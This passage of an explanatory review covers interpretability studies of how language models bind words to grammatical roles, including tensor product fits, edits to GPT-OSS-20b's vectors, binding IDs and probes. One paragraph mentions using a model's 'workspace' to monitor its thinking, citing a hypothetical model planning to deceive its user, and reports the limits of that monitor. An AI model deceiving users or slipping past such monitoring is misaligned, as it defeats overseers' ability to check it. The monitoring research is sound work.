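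These comparisons show that schemes with more roles don't always fit better. They are less useful for the language tasks, where the task-specific scheme has more roles and only a small lead. For passivization and tense, McCoy and colleagues rely on separate evidence from editing the model's vectors. Edits that matched the sentence's grammar worked better than mismatched edits that moved a word between the same two positions.

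### How far the results carry

The researchers in both 2026 studies generated all their sentences and problems from templates. In the language tasks, every main clause runs from subject to verb to object, no noun, verb or adjective occurs twice in a sentence, and every word is a single token. The arithmetic task has only two forms, a * b + c and a + b * c, with numbers from −9 to 9. The fit used 10,718 of the 13,718 possible expressions. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could perform any of their tasks perfectly. Much of ordinary language can't be handled that way, and a formula that works for "The spy helped the poet" may do much worse on a newspaper article.

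McCoy and colleagues used their knowledge of each domain to hand-write the parsers that assign roles for these templates. Some roles include a lot of context. An arithmetic expression has at most eight tokens, but the task has 185 roles, partly because a digit's role records which operators came before it. A 6 can therefore contribute differently after a plus sign than after a multiplication sign without the difference counting as misfit. This makes the fits less surprising than they would be with only a few roles, though a sum of bindings still has to reproduce everything else.

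McCoy and colleagues also assumed that a token contains the same bindings in every layer, though they doubt this. A fit can succeed even if it includes more bindings than the layer uses, so the result doesn't show that all 25 layers record the whole sentence so far.

Both 2026 studies are preprints, largely from one group of researchers. McCoy co-wrote both, and Smolensky co-wrote the larger one. When that study appeared, only part of its code was public, which makes the GPT-OSS experiment harder for others to repeat.

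The BERT study came from a different group, and McCoy and colleagues cite two other groups that found related structure in transformers. Bronzini and colleagues (2025) and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built probes that decode something like role-filler bindings from the models' vectors. Their results are independent evidence that the vectors contain this information. But a probe doesn't have to account for the rest of the vector, so these results don't confirm that sums of bindings fit language models as closely as the 2026 fits suggest.

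## Do networks use the structure that the fit finds?

A fitted tensor product can replace a network's whole vector and leave its answers nearly unchanged. This shows that the fitted vector contains what the network needs, but not that each binding has its own effect. A stricter test is to replace one binding and keep the rest of the network's own vector. If the vector consists of bindings, the network should respond as if one element of its input had changed.

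### Surgery on a three-letter list

Soulos and colleagues introduced edits of this kind under the name constituent surgery. Suppose a network has read the list QMZ, and an experimenter wants it to behave as if it had read QMU. The fitted formula gives the contribution of each letter in each position, after multiplication by W. With invented vectors of three entries, the contributions might be:

| Part of the formula | Contribution |
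|---|---|
| Q in first position | [2, 0, 1] |
| M in second position | [1, 3, 0] |
| Z in third position | [0, 1, 4] |
| U in third position | [3, −1, 2] |
| The constant b | [1, 1, 1] |

The formula's vector for QMZ is then [4, 5, 6]. The network's own vector will differ slightly, so let it be [4.2, 4.9, 6.1]. Surgery has three steps:

1. Subtract the contribution of Z in third position, which leaves [4.2, 3.9, 2.1].
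2. Add the contribution of U in third position, which gives [7.2, 2.9, 4.1].
3. Give the result to the decoder and check its output. A network that reverses lists should now produce UMQ.

All three entries change, so the edit doesn't depend on finding one entry that stores the third letter.

The formula gives the vector [7, 3, 4] for QMU. The edited vector differs from it by [0.2, −0.1, 0.1], which is the misfit for QMZ. The decoder therefore receives the new list's bindings plus the old list's misfit. In this respect, surgery is a harder test than replacing the whole vector, which removes the misfit. If the misfit contained something important about Z, such as a joint effect of M and Z, it would conflict with the binding for U.

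Patching and steering are two more common ways of editing a network's vectors. In patching, researchers run the network on a second input and copy some of the resulting vectors into the first run. In steering, they add a vector that makes a certain behaviour more likely, such as an average of the vectors for inputs with some property. Both methods derive the edit from the network's activity on particular examples, whereas surgery calculates it from the formula. McCoy and colleagues also contrast surgery with distributed alignment search, which trains its model of the network specifically to make edits succeed. The tensor product fit never uses the outcome of an edit, so each edit tests a prediction that could have failed.

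### Small networks and full stops

Soulos and colleagues first tried replacing bindings in their network for translating SCAN commands. In "jump opposite left", for example, they replaced the binding for "opposite" with the one for "around". The output should then alternate between left turns and jumps, instead of being two left turns followed by a jump. Changing one word can change the roles of others in this network, so they updated those bindings too. They never replaced "and" or "after", because these words affect the roles of too many others.

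Soulos and colleagues also made several edits in a row. One example starts with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and ends with "look right thrice after walk around right thrice" after five edits. The network's output was correct at every stage, and they report high accuracy even for long chains of edits. The final vector still contains the misfit of the original command, though only three of the eight words are unchanged. So in this network, the misfit does little to make the output follow the original words.

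In 2026, McCoy and colleagues applied surgery to the perceptrons, GRUs and bottleneck transformers that they had trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters. The edits almost always succeeded. The researchers left out the standard transformers because each vector in those models seems to hold a single binding, so replacing that binding would mean replacing the whole vector.

They then edited the full-stop vectors of seven language models to replace one noun in a list of five, or one subject or object in a sentence with two subject-verb-object clauses. The decoder wrote out the edited text nearly as accurately as it did the original text from unedited vectors. This shows that the bindings are separable. However, the decoder is a separate network, so the result doesn't show whether the language models themselves use the bindings.

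### Changing what GPT-OSS-20b has read

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS-20b across their six tasks, with 100 examples of each kind. The model itself produced the answers, and it gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average.

Each edit must change many vectors because, in the fitted formula, each token's vector contains bindings for that token and all earlier ones. To change the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 into an 8, the researchers replaced its binding in the vectors of the 3 and every later token, in all 25 layers. The answer should then change from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time.

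The edit changes only what the vectors record about one number. It contains no information about the new answer, −34, so the model has to calculate it. This is good evidence that the model computes with the edited information, since an edit that merely made a particular answer more likely would have to contain information about that answer.

Other edits keep the filler and change its role. Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists" in the task of converting sentences to the present tense. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, the edit at the token "tourists" is

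E<sub>tourists</sub> − W(polite ⊗ r<sub>object adjective, object noun</sub>) + W(polite ⊗ r<sub>subject adjective, object noun</sub>).

Only the first half of the two-part role changes, and "polite" has the same filler vector in both terms. With matching edits to the other vectors that should change under the formula, the model should write "The polite economists stop the tourists".

The table gives the accuracy of this edit and several others:

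| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Change how many times a function repeats a list | 100% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Change which list the function receives | 96% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98% |
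| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Nine of these ten are above the overall average, so the examples are more favourable than the full set. Some failures could be mistakes the model would make anyway, especially on syllogisms.

Moving a relative clause from a singular noun to a plural one also requires its verb to change, for example from "helps" to "help". The model makes this change in its answer, which suggests that it treats the clause as part of the new noun phrase.

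### Word order and distributed structure

These edits may only move words to new positions in the sequence and have nothing to do with grammar. GPT-OSS-20b has no built-in position vectors in its residual stream, so the edits can't simply be altering those, but the model could have learned its own code for position.

To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
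- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, attaching "popular" to "librarian" moves it from fifth word to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. In one sentence, "popular" moves from a phrase about the subject to the object. In the other, it moves from the object itself to a phrase within it. The researchers calculated an edit for each sentence and applied both edits to both sentences. If only word positions mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable.

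Edits that matched the sentence's grammar succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases. Mismatched edits succeeded in at most 7% of cases for sentences with prepositional phrases, like the two above, and in 0% to 61% for sentences with relative clauses. Grammar clearly affects whether an edit succeeds, but position seems to matter too in sentences with relative clauses.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether they needed to edit so many vectors. They repeated the experiments but changed only the vectors at the token in question, leaving its traces at other tokens in place. Edits to fillers worked almost as well as before, but edits to roles became much less accurate. They conclude that a word's identity is fairly localized at its own token, while information about structure is more distributed.

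This conclusion depends on whether the model recomputes the other tokens' vectors after the edit. If it does, attention can carry the new word into those vectors, and the edit is local only at the start. The result for roles makes sense either way. If the edit changes the role of "polite" only at its own token, the vector at "tourists" still encodes "polite" as describing the tourists, so the model has contradictory information.

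### Predicting pairs that the fit never saw

Replacing Z with U in third position tests additivity but not factorization, because it would work just as well if "Z third" and "U third" were unrelated entries in a lookup table. To test factorization, McCoy and colleagues withheld some symbol-position pairs from the fit, then used the fit to predict them.

For the letter networks, the researchers fitted the formula to lists in which A never came first, B never came second, and so on up to F in sixth position. They also excluded the same letter-position pairs counted from the right. The lists included A in other positions and other letters in first position, and the contribution of "A first" had to be estimated from these. They then tested the formula on six-letter lists with up to four of the withheld pairs.

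The comparison is with the best result possible if the contributions of different pairs have nothing in common. Take the list AMCDQW, where the fit has never seen A first, C third or D fourth. The familiar pairs place M, Q and W correctly. That leaves three letters for three empty positions, and with no basis for choosing among the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, a guess is right one time in six. In general, the chance of getting the whole list right with n unseen pairs is 1/n!:

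| Unseen pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 100% | 50% | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |

This baseline is generous because it assumes the guesser always knows which letters are left over. With one unseen pair, only one place remains for the last letter, so even a perfect score is no evidence of shared vectors.

Two kinds of network with known structure served as controls. One had an encoder that produces tensor products by design, and the other was the network with a separate random vector for every pair, which an ordinary fit had matched well. When some pairs were withheld from the fit, it still predicted the tensor product encoder's vectors for them well, but it failed completely on the random vectors. The held-out test can therefore detect a lookup table that an ordinary fit misses.

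Trained networks mostly behaved like the tensor product control. For the letter networks, all but one combination of architecture and task scored well above chance on average when several pairs were unseen. Some scores stayed near 100% however many pairs were unseen, while others varied widely between copies of the same network. The exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave letters. The fits to this transformer were perfect on lists with two other unseen pairs, B second and E fifth, which McCoy and colleagues had set aside for choosing the fit's settings, so the failure seems to depend on the particular letters or positions involved.

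The full-stop vectors of all seven language models also gave results well above chance, except in the earliest layer tested, where some scores were at or below chance. The penalty on unnecessary dimensions was essential. In preliminary tests on three of the models, with five unseen pairs, the fits scored between 86% and 90% with the penalty and about 0% without it. Without the penalty, the formula could act as a lookup table, which can't predict missing entries. The penalty can't create regularities in the network's own vectors, so the large difference is not a reason to distrust the results.

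For GPT-OSS-20b, the fits did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic. In the preliminary tests with two unseen pairs, they reached 94% on syllogisms and about 100% on the code and language tasks, but only 43% on arithmetic, which is below chance (50%). One possible reason is that withholding several of the ten digits from each place leaves few to learn from. Another is that the model gives each digit a partly separate vector in each place, as a lookup table would. So although edits to numbers work very well, there is no good evidence that the model's bindings for numbers have reusable parts.

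McCoy and colleagues used rigid sentence templates for the language models so that the withheld pairs were really new. Without them, "doctor" might never be the subject but still appear elsewhere at the same position in the sentence. If the model partly tracks position, it might then be possible to infer what "doctor" contributes as a subject. Fixed templates prevent this, but they limit the results to a narrower range of sentences than the original fits covered. Within that range, the held-out test gives the best evidence so far that language models share fillers and roles across bindings. Zhang and McCoy had found the same for embedding models.

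### Why do networks still fail on new combinations?

If networks build their vectors from reusable parts, they should be good at combining those parts in new ways, but researchers have often found that networks aren't good at this. Lake and Baroni created the SCAN dataset in 2018 to test this ability and found that recurrent networks lacked it in important respects. In 2020, Kim and Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object.

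Those networks were small and trained from scratch, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. But McCoy and colleagues cite similar findings from as late as 2025, including work on analogies in large language models. Large language models are also harder to test in the same way, because their training text is so vast that a researcher can rarely be sure a combination is new to them.

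The held-out test doesn't contradict these failures, because it withholds pairs only from the fit. When the formula predicts the contribution of "C third", the network has already learned from many lists with C in third position. The test checks whether the vector the network learned for that pair follows the same pattern as the others. Kim and Linzen instead tested whether a network would produce a suitable vector for a pair it had never encountered, and use that vector correctly.

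McCoy and colleagues explain how a network could pass one test and fail the other with the example of word2vec, a system from 2013 that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors reportedly have regularities such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen.

Later researchers questioned how well such equations hold. Where they do hold, the regularity comes from training. Word2vec itself is just a table with an adjustable vector for each word, and nothing in its design enforces the equations. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary and the equation would fail, even if the rest of the table were perfectly regular.

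A network that encodes sentences could similarly learn regular vectors for all the pairs in its training data without learning an operation that produces the right vector for every possible pair. This would limit Smolensky's explanation of systematicity, which assumes that the network forms every binding by the same operation. McCoy and colleagues present this as a possibility and leave it to future work to test whether it applies to networks more complex than a table.

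A direct test would be to withhold a pair from both the network and the fit, then compare the network's vector for that pair with the one the formula predicts. If the vectors differ, the encoder has not extended its pattern to the new pair. If they match but the output is wrong, the fault is in the decoder. Researchers could also give the decoder the predicted vector to see whether it can use a binding that the encoder never learned to produce.

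### Reading roles from a smaller part of the vector

The edits to GPT-OSS-20b apply to the full residual stream. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) asked whether role information is also present in a small part of it that people can translate into words. Gurnee and colleagues had identified this part earlier that year and called it a workspace. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token. At any moment, the workspace consists of the few of these directions that best account for the current vector. It makes up only about 6% to 7% of the variation in the residual stream.

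Translating these directions into words gives a list of active concepts, but perhaps not their arrangement. This matters for a proposal to use the workspace to monitor what a language model is thinking, because a list of concepts alone would not distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model".

Dawlah and colleagues tested three open language models on sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". They varied the order and construction so that neither would reveal who did what. Then they trained linear probes to tell whether a given person was acting or being acted upon. The table shows the probes' accuracy on vectors from the end of the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

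| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The workspace reveals even less about roles than a random subspace of the same size. More flexible probes did not change this ordering.

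The probes often failed on words they hadn't learned from. At the end of the sentence, a probe trained on two pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, was right only about 28% of the time on a third pair, using the full residual stream. At the person's own token, the figure was about 60%. This might seem to count against shared role vectors, but tensor products don't predict good transfer here. In a tensor product, exchanging the doctor and the nurse changes the vector by a multiple of

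(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient),

where the agent is the one acting and the patient the one acted upon. For a driver and a passenger, the change is a multiple of (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient). The role part is the same, but the filler part is different, so a linear probe that detects one change need not detect the other.

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to steer the models by pushing the vector along a direction associated with a person's role. They then asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and measured the log-odds of "doctor" against "lawyer". In one example without steering, the log-odds averaged 8.56 when the doctor was the agent and −1.69 when the doctor was the patient. The gap of 10.25 measures how strongly the answer depends on the doctor's role. A push that adds 1 to both values makes "doctor" more likely in both cases but leaves the gap unchanged.

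In Gemma-3-12B, a push in either direction shifted the log-odds by almost 1 in that direction, while a random push of the same size had almost no effect. But in all three models, the push changed the gap no more than comparable control pushes did, including pushes for a person who wasn't in the sentence. In Qwen3.6-27B, the push did not reliably steer the report either.

This negative result is weak because the editing method failed a basic check. When Dawlah and colleagues tried to swap one person for another in the workspace, the answer barely changed in any model. They also edited only one layer at one token, which might leave the binding unchanged wherever the model stores it. In GPT-OSS-20b, changing a role at one token often failed even when the edit covered every layer.

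The workspace does sometimes matter for roles, however. When the researchers removed its ten most active directions at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%, though the model could still usually identify which person matched a description of their work. Removing a random subspace of the same size did little harm. They found no such role-specific damage in the other two models. The reason for the difference is unclear, because Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions and is also larger than the other Gemma model.

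These results limit what researchers can learn about bindings by translating the workspace into words. They also show that steering a model's report about a role doesn't prove that the role's binding has changed. The results are consistent with the tensor product fits, which describe the full residual stream, where a probe can easily read roles. But they don't confirm the fits, because a probe would also succeed if each person-role pair had its own unrelated vector.

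## Could another account of binding explain the same findings?

If a network gave every word-role pair its own unrelated vector and added these vectors up, probes could still read the roles, and experimenters could still edit one binding at a time. Most of the results so far therefore fit more than one account of binding. To choose between the accounts, we need results that would differ between them.

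### A separate feature for every pair

The simplest rival keeps the Linear Representation Hypothesis and enlarges the list of concepts. Instead of "cats" and "subject", the network has the single concept "cats-as-subject". Zhang and McCoy write the hypothesis as

h = Σ c<sub>i</sub>,

where h is the network's vector and each c<sub>i</sub> is the vector for one concept. In the tensor product hypothesis, f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub> takes the place of c<sub>i</sub>. Both hypotheses therefore allow a sum of pair vectors. The tensor product adds a claim about how the pair vectors are related.

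Separate pair features require many more vectors than a tensor product, for example 500,000 instead of 10,050 for 10,000 words in 50 roles. This comparison flatters the tensor product a little, because it leaves out the matrix W. If the network's vectors have 1,000 entries, the filler vectors 100 and the role vectors 20, the totals are:

- **Pair features:** 500,000 × 1,000 = 500 million numbers.
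- **Tensor product:** 1 million for the fillers, 1,000 for the roles and 2 million for W, or about 3 million numbers.

Pair features would be harder to learn than to fit inside the vector. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for far more than 1,000 directions that are nearly at right angles, but training would have to set each pair's vector using only sentences that contain the pair, and many words are rare in most roles. Still, a model with 20 billion weights could store 500 million numbers, so counting the numbers to be learned makes unrelated pair vectors unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

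The stronger evidence is that fits can predict pairs withheld from them, though not for numbers in GPT-OSS-20b's arithmetic. Zhang and McCoy's fits also predicted withheld pairs in their list networks. They withheld one item from each of the six positions, then tested lists with at least one withheld pair. The fitted vectors gave the right output 94% of the time on average, from 82% for a GRU that copies lists to 100% for the simple recurrent networks.

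McCoy and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks use atomic concepts as well as systematic bindings. A language model might, for example, have an extra vector for a very common combination. Withholding a few pairs from a fit wouldn't reveal this.

### Binding by a shared tag

A network can also bind two things by marking both with the same tag. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such tags, which they call binding IDs. In their main task, the model is given a short text stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and has to name the city where Bob lives.

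On their account, the model adds one tag to its vectors for "Alice" and "France" and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer the question, it looks for the country with the same tag as Bob. The vector at the token for a country is

f(country) + t<sub>k</sub>,

where t<sub>k</sub> is the tag for the k-th pair. The vectors for names have the same form, with their own version of each tag.

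Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b, Meta's 2023 language model. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging the difference between the model's vectors for second and first countries. Then they added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

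| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. Exchanging both sets of tags made them match again and restored the right answers, which wouldn't have happened if the edits had merely damaged the vectors. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

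Tags from one task also work in another, though less well. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the original tags, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, 47% with tags from a task about biographies, and 30% with no tags. They also found a question-answering task in which the model binds by a method other than tags.

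### Adding or multiplying

Tags use additive binding, which adds the item's vector to a vector for its place, whereas tensor products use multiplicative binding. The letters from the earlier examples show the difference. A is [1, 2], B is [3, 1], and the vectors for first and second position are [1, 0] and [1, 1].

| List | First letter plus its tag | Second letter plus its tag | Sum of both | Tensor product |
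|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | [2, 2] | [4, 2] | [6, 4] | [4, 3; 3, 1] |
| BA | [4, 1] | [2, 3] | [6, 4] | [4, 1; 3, 2] |

Added tags distinguish the lists as long as the network keeps the two letters at separate tokens. Once it sums them into one vector, it loses the order, because the sum doesn't record which tag came with which letter. Added tags therefore can't explain how a language model's vector at the full stop holds five nouns in order, or how a recurrent network reverses a list from a single vector. Those networks need a form of binding that still records which items go together after the vectors are summed.

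At a single token, however, a good fit doesn't show which of the two kinds of binding the network uses. If we append a 1 to the filler vector and another to the role vector, A in first position becomes [1, 2, 1] ⊗ [1, 0, 1], and the table of products includes every entry of each vector multiplied by 1. W can keep these entries, discard the rest and add the two vectors, so an added tag is also a linearly transformed TPR. The fits to standard transformers on letter lists used one binding per vector, so their success is compatible with added tags.

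An experiment can distinguish the two kinds of binding by moving different items between the same two positions. With added tags, moving any letter from first to second position changes its vector by [1, 1] − [1, 0] = [0, 1]. With a tensor product, the change depends on the letter: it is [0, 1; 0, 2] for A and [0, 3; 0, 1] for B. If binding is additive, a change measured on some words should therefore work equally well on all others.

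Feng and Steinhardt's edits come close to this test, since one average change worked for many countries. But an average change could also work under multiplicative binding if the words have similar vectors, as country names probably do. A stricter test would compare the average change with one calculated for each word. If the word-specific change worked better, the binding would not be purely additive.

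Dawlah and colleagues trained role probes that often failed on people who weren't in the training data. This is weak evidence for another account of binding, because the probes should have transferred better if the model marked every agent by adding the same vector. But the probes were trained on so few people that they may have relied on features of those individuals.

### Finding an item in a long list

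Later work suggests that a tag often records a pair's place in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes this as the prevailing view. On this view, a model asked who loves pie works out that pie is in the second clause, then retrieves the name from that clause. Feng and Steinhardt had found that changing the tokens' position encodings made little difference to the answers. The two findings are compatible if the model writes the pair's place into the vectors early on, so that the information stays with them when an experimenter moves them.

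The evidence for retrieval by position came mostly from texts with two or three pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui examined texts with seven in 2024, but according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, position alone predicted the model's behaviour poorly there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of texts that would separate three possible mechanisms. A small version looks like this:

| Text | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
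|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Alternative | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the alternative text and copied its vector at the last token into the run on the original. The new answer indicates what the copied vector contained:

- **Jam** means that the vector contained a position, since Ann is second in the alternative text and jam is second in the original. This is the positional mechanism.
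- **Ale** means that it contained the name Ann, which the model used to look up her drink in the original. This is the lexical mechanism.
- **Pie** means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself. This is the reflexive mechanism.

If the copied vector had no effect, the answer would remain "tea".

These models use the seemingly roundabout reflexive mechanism because they can only attend to earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain any information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't look for a name whose vector contains information about tea, and must first establish a pointer to Tim.

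In texts with 20 groups of three items, Gemma-2-2b relied on position near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. When none of the three mechanisms predicted the answer, the model usually chose an item close to the one at the copied position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar mixtures in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' next-token probabilities.

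These mechanisms concern retrieval, while a tensor product describes storage, so both accounts could be true. Looking up an item by position and by partner would correspond to two role schemes. Tea could have the role "fourth" and also the role "what Tim loves". A fit can include both bindings, but if it used only one scheme, the other binding would end up in the residual error. McCoy and colleagues found that predecessor roles fitted word lists worse than positional roles did, but their lists had at most five nouns, and position may be less dominant in longer lists.

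We would also expect the near misses if neighbouring positions have similar role vectors, because similar vectors cause more crosstalk. When Feng and Steinhardt constructed artificial tags, the model similarly confused tags that were close together but could use tags that were far apart. This counts against a separate register for each position, but it doesn't help decide between tags and tensor products, since either can have similar vectors for neighbouring positions.

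### Attention as unbinding

A third account locates binding in the attention operation. For each token, attention multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, then returns an average of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, interprets the keys as roles and the values as fillers. In this interpretation, the query selects a role and the average returns its filler.

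The connection is exact if the weights are simply the inner products of the query q with the keys k<sub>j</sub>. For values v<sub>j</sub>, the output is then

Σ v<sub>j</sub> (q · k<sub>j</sub>) = (Σ v<sub>j</sub> ⊗ k<sub>j</sub>) q,

which is the formula for unbinding from a tensor product representation. Take the two position vectors as keys, the letters A and B as values, and the unbinding vector [1, −1] as the query. The inner products are 1 and 0, so the output is A. McCoy and colleagues credit Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber with drawing connections between transformer memory and tensor products in 2021.

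Standard attention instead applies a function called softmax, which replaces each inner product s with e<sup>s</sup> and divides by the total. Leaving out a scaling factor, inner products of 1 and 0 give weights of 73% and 27%, so the output is a mixture of A and B:

0.73 × [1, 2] + 0.27 × [3, 1] ≈ [1.54, 1.73].

If the query vector is ten times as long, the weight on A rises to 99.995%. Ordinary attention can therefore approach exact unbinding but never reach it.

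In this account, the bindings remain spread over many tokens, each with its own key and value. The tensor product fits concern something else, several bindings within one vector. Attention could produce those too. Each layer has many attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with different matrices. Suppose one head always attends to the subject and another to the object. For "cats chase dogs", they would add

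M<sub>1</sub> cats + M<sub>2</sub> dogs

to the residual stream, where M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> are the matrices that the two heads apply to a word. This sum has the form of a linearly transformed TPR, although no step multiplies a filler vector by a role vector. The choice of head supplies the role. Dhayalkar similarly treats each head as a separate binding scheme.

This mathematics doesn't establish that trained transformers work this way. Dhayalkar offers a conceptual synthesis and lists conditions under which attention resembles binding, including that the keys are nearly at right angles to one another and that each query selects only a few tokens. Real heads often have several functions and spread their attention widely, which mixes the bindings. In 2025, Smolensky and colleagues published a related argument about in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task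 from examples in its prompt. McCoy and colleagues describe that argument as a theoretical demonstration that an algorithm based on tensor products can explain this ability, so it shows what transformers could achieve.

For trained models, McCoy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knittel and colleagues, who found evidence that GPT-2 uses parts of its architecture as a role-filler account would predict. The tag and retrieval experiments also study trained models, and they change the models' vectors to test the effect on behaviour.

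### Probes that assume role-filler structure

Ordinary probes for the subject and the object are separate, so each can use any directions for "cats" and "dogs". A probe based on a tensor product has to derive both sets of directions from the same filler vectors. If it is nearly as accurate despite this restriction, the directions for different roles are related. There would be no reason to expect this if the network had an unrelated feature for each pair of role and filler.

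Bronzini and colleagues built probes of roughly this kind for transformers, as did Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg. Bronzini and colleagues call theirs a hyperdimensional probe, after hyperdimensional computing, another name for vector symbolic architectures. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg report "shared structure across linear directions" in their title. Such structure is evidence for reusable fillers and roles over atomic pairs, at least in the part of the vector that the probes read.

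### Four methods from one fit

Zhang and McCoy take a different approach to choosing between accounts. Researchers have studied networks with several methods that developed largely separately. Zhang and McCoy argue that if the networks' vectors are tensor products, four of these methods should work, and researchers should be able to calculate the results of all four from a single fit.

Additive analogies follow from representing a sentence as a sum of bindings, because replacing one binding then shifts the representation in the same way in every sentence. For the embedding model ModernBERT, the shifts caused by changing the subject in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The shifts calculated from the fit matched the real ones more closely, at 0.94. Across all the networks, analogies built from the fit were at least as accurate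 as the usual kind, and they required running the network on one input instead of three.

Each linear probe approximately undoes W, unbinds the chosen role, and compares the result with the filler vectors. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one matrix. The table compares some of these probes with probes trained in the usual way.

| Network and item | Trained probe | Probe built from the fit |
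|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma, subject | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, object | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| ModernBERT, subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| GRU that reverses lists, last item | 100% | 100% |
| GRU that reverses lists, first item | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM that reverses lists, first item | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| LSTM that copies lists, fifth item | 85.1% | 71.7% |

In the reversing networks, both kinds of probe score poorly on the first item, which the decoder outputs last. The fit therefore captures where linear reading fails as well as where it succeeds. The decoders still produce that item correctly from the fitted vectors, so they must use a nonlinear method to find it.

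Undoing W is the weakest step. For the simple recurrent networks, it means recovering 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers from a vector of 256, which is impossible in general. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse that limits the effect of unreliable directions. They set the strength of this limit using 128 of the network's vectors whose bindings are known. They say they have no principled explanation for why it works so well.

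**Sparse autoencoders** are small networks that rewrite a vector as a weighted sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang and McCoy built theirs with 159 features, one for each word-role pair in their sentences. They measured how often a feature was more active in a sentence with its pair than in a sentence without it. The average was above 99% for five of the six models and 95% for Qwen3-8B. The constructed autoencoders also reproduced the vectors well, as the R² values show:

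| Model | Tensor product fit | Autoencoder built from the fit | Autoencoder trained on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

For the language models, the autoencoder reproduces much more of the variation than the fit it is derived from, probably because it takes the model's vector as input, while the fit takes the words. Its feature for "actor as subject" can be more active in one sentence than in another, and these differences can carry information about how the words interact. An R² of 0.98 here therefore doesn't mean that fixed bindings account for 98% of the variation.

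Activation patching normally takes its vectors from a second run of the model. In Zhang and McCoy's example, one prompt says that an actor will see a student, the other replaces the actor with a linguist, and the model completes a passive version of the sentence. Patching the right vector changes the answer from "actor" to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the new vector by exchanging the two bindings. The effects of the real and calculated patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher across all layers and tokens in three language models. Many of these patches probably had almost no effect, which a calculated patch can easily match, but the average difference between the two methods was also tiny.

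### Does this confirm the tensor product?

All four derivations would still work if each filler-role pair had its own vector. In an analogy, the vectors for unchanged pairs cancel whether or not they share any parts. A linear probe can pick out each pair vector if the vectors are linearly independent. The sparse autoencoder already has a feature for each pair, and patching replaces one pair vector with another. McCoy and colleagues themselves say that the Linear Representation Hypothesis unifies analogies, probes and sparse autoencoders.

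Zhang and McCoy see a sign of shared structure in the probes because probes for different roles use the same filler vectors. But their sentence fits had enough dimensions to act as a lookup table, so sharing filler vectors did not really restrict the filler-role pairs.

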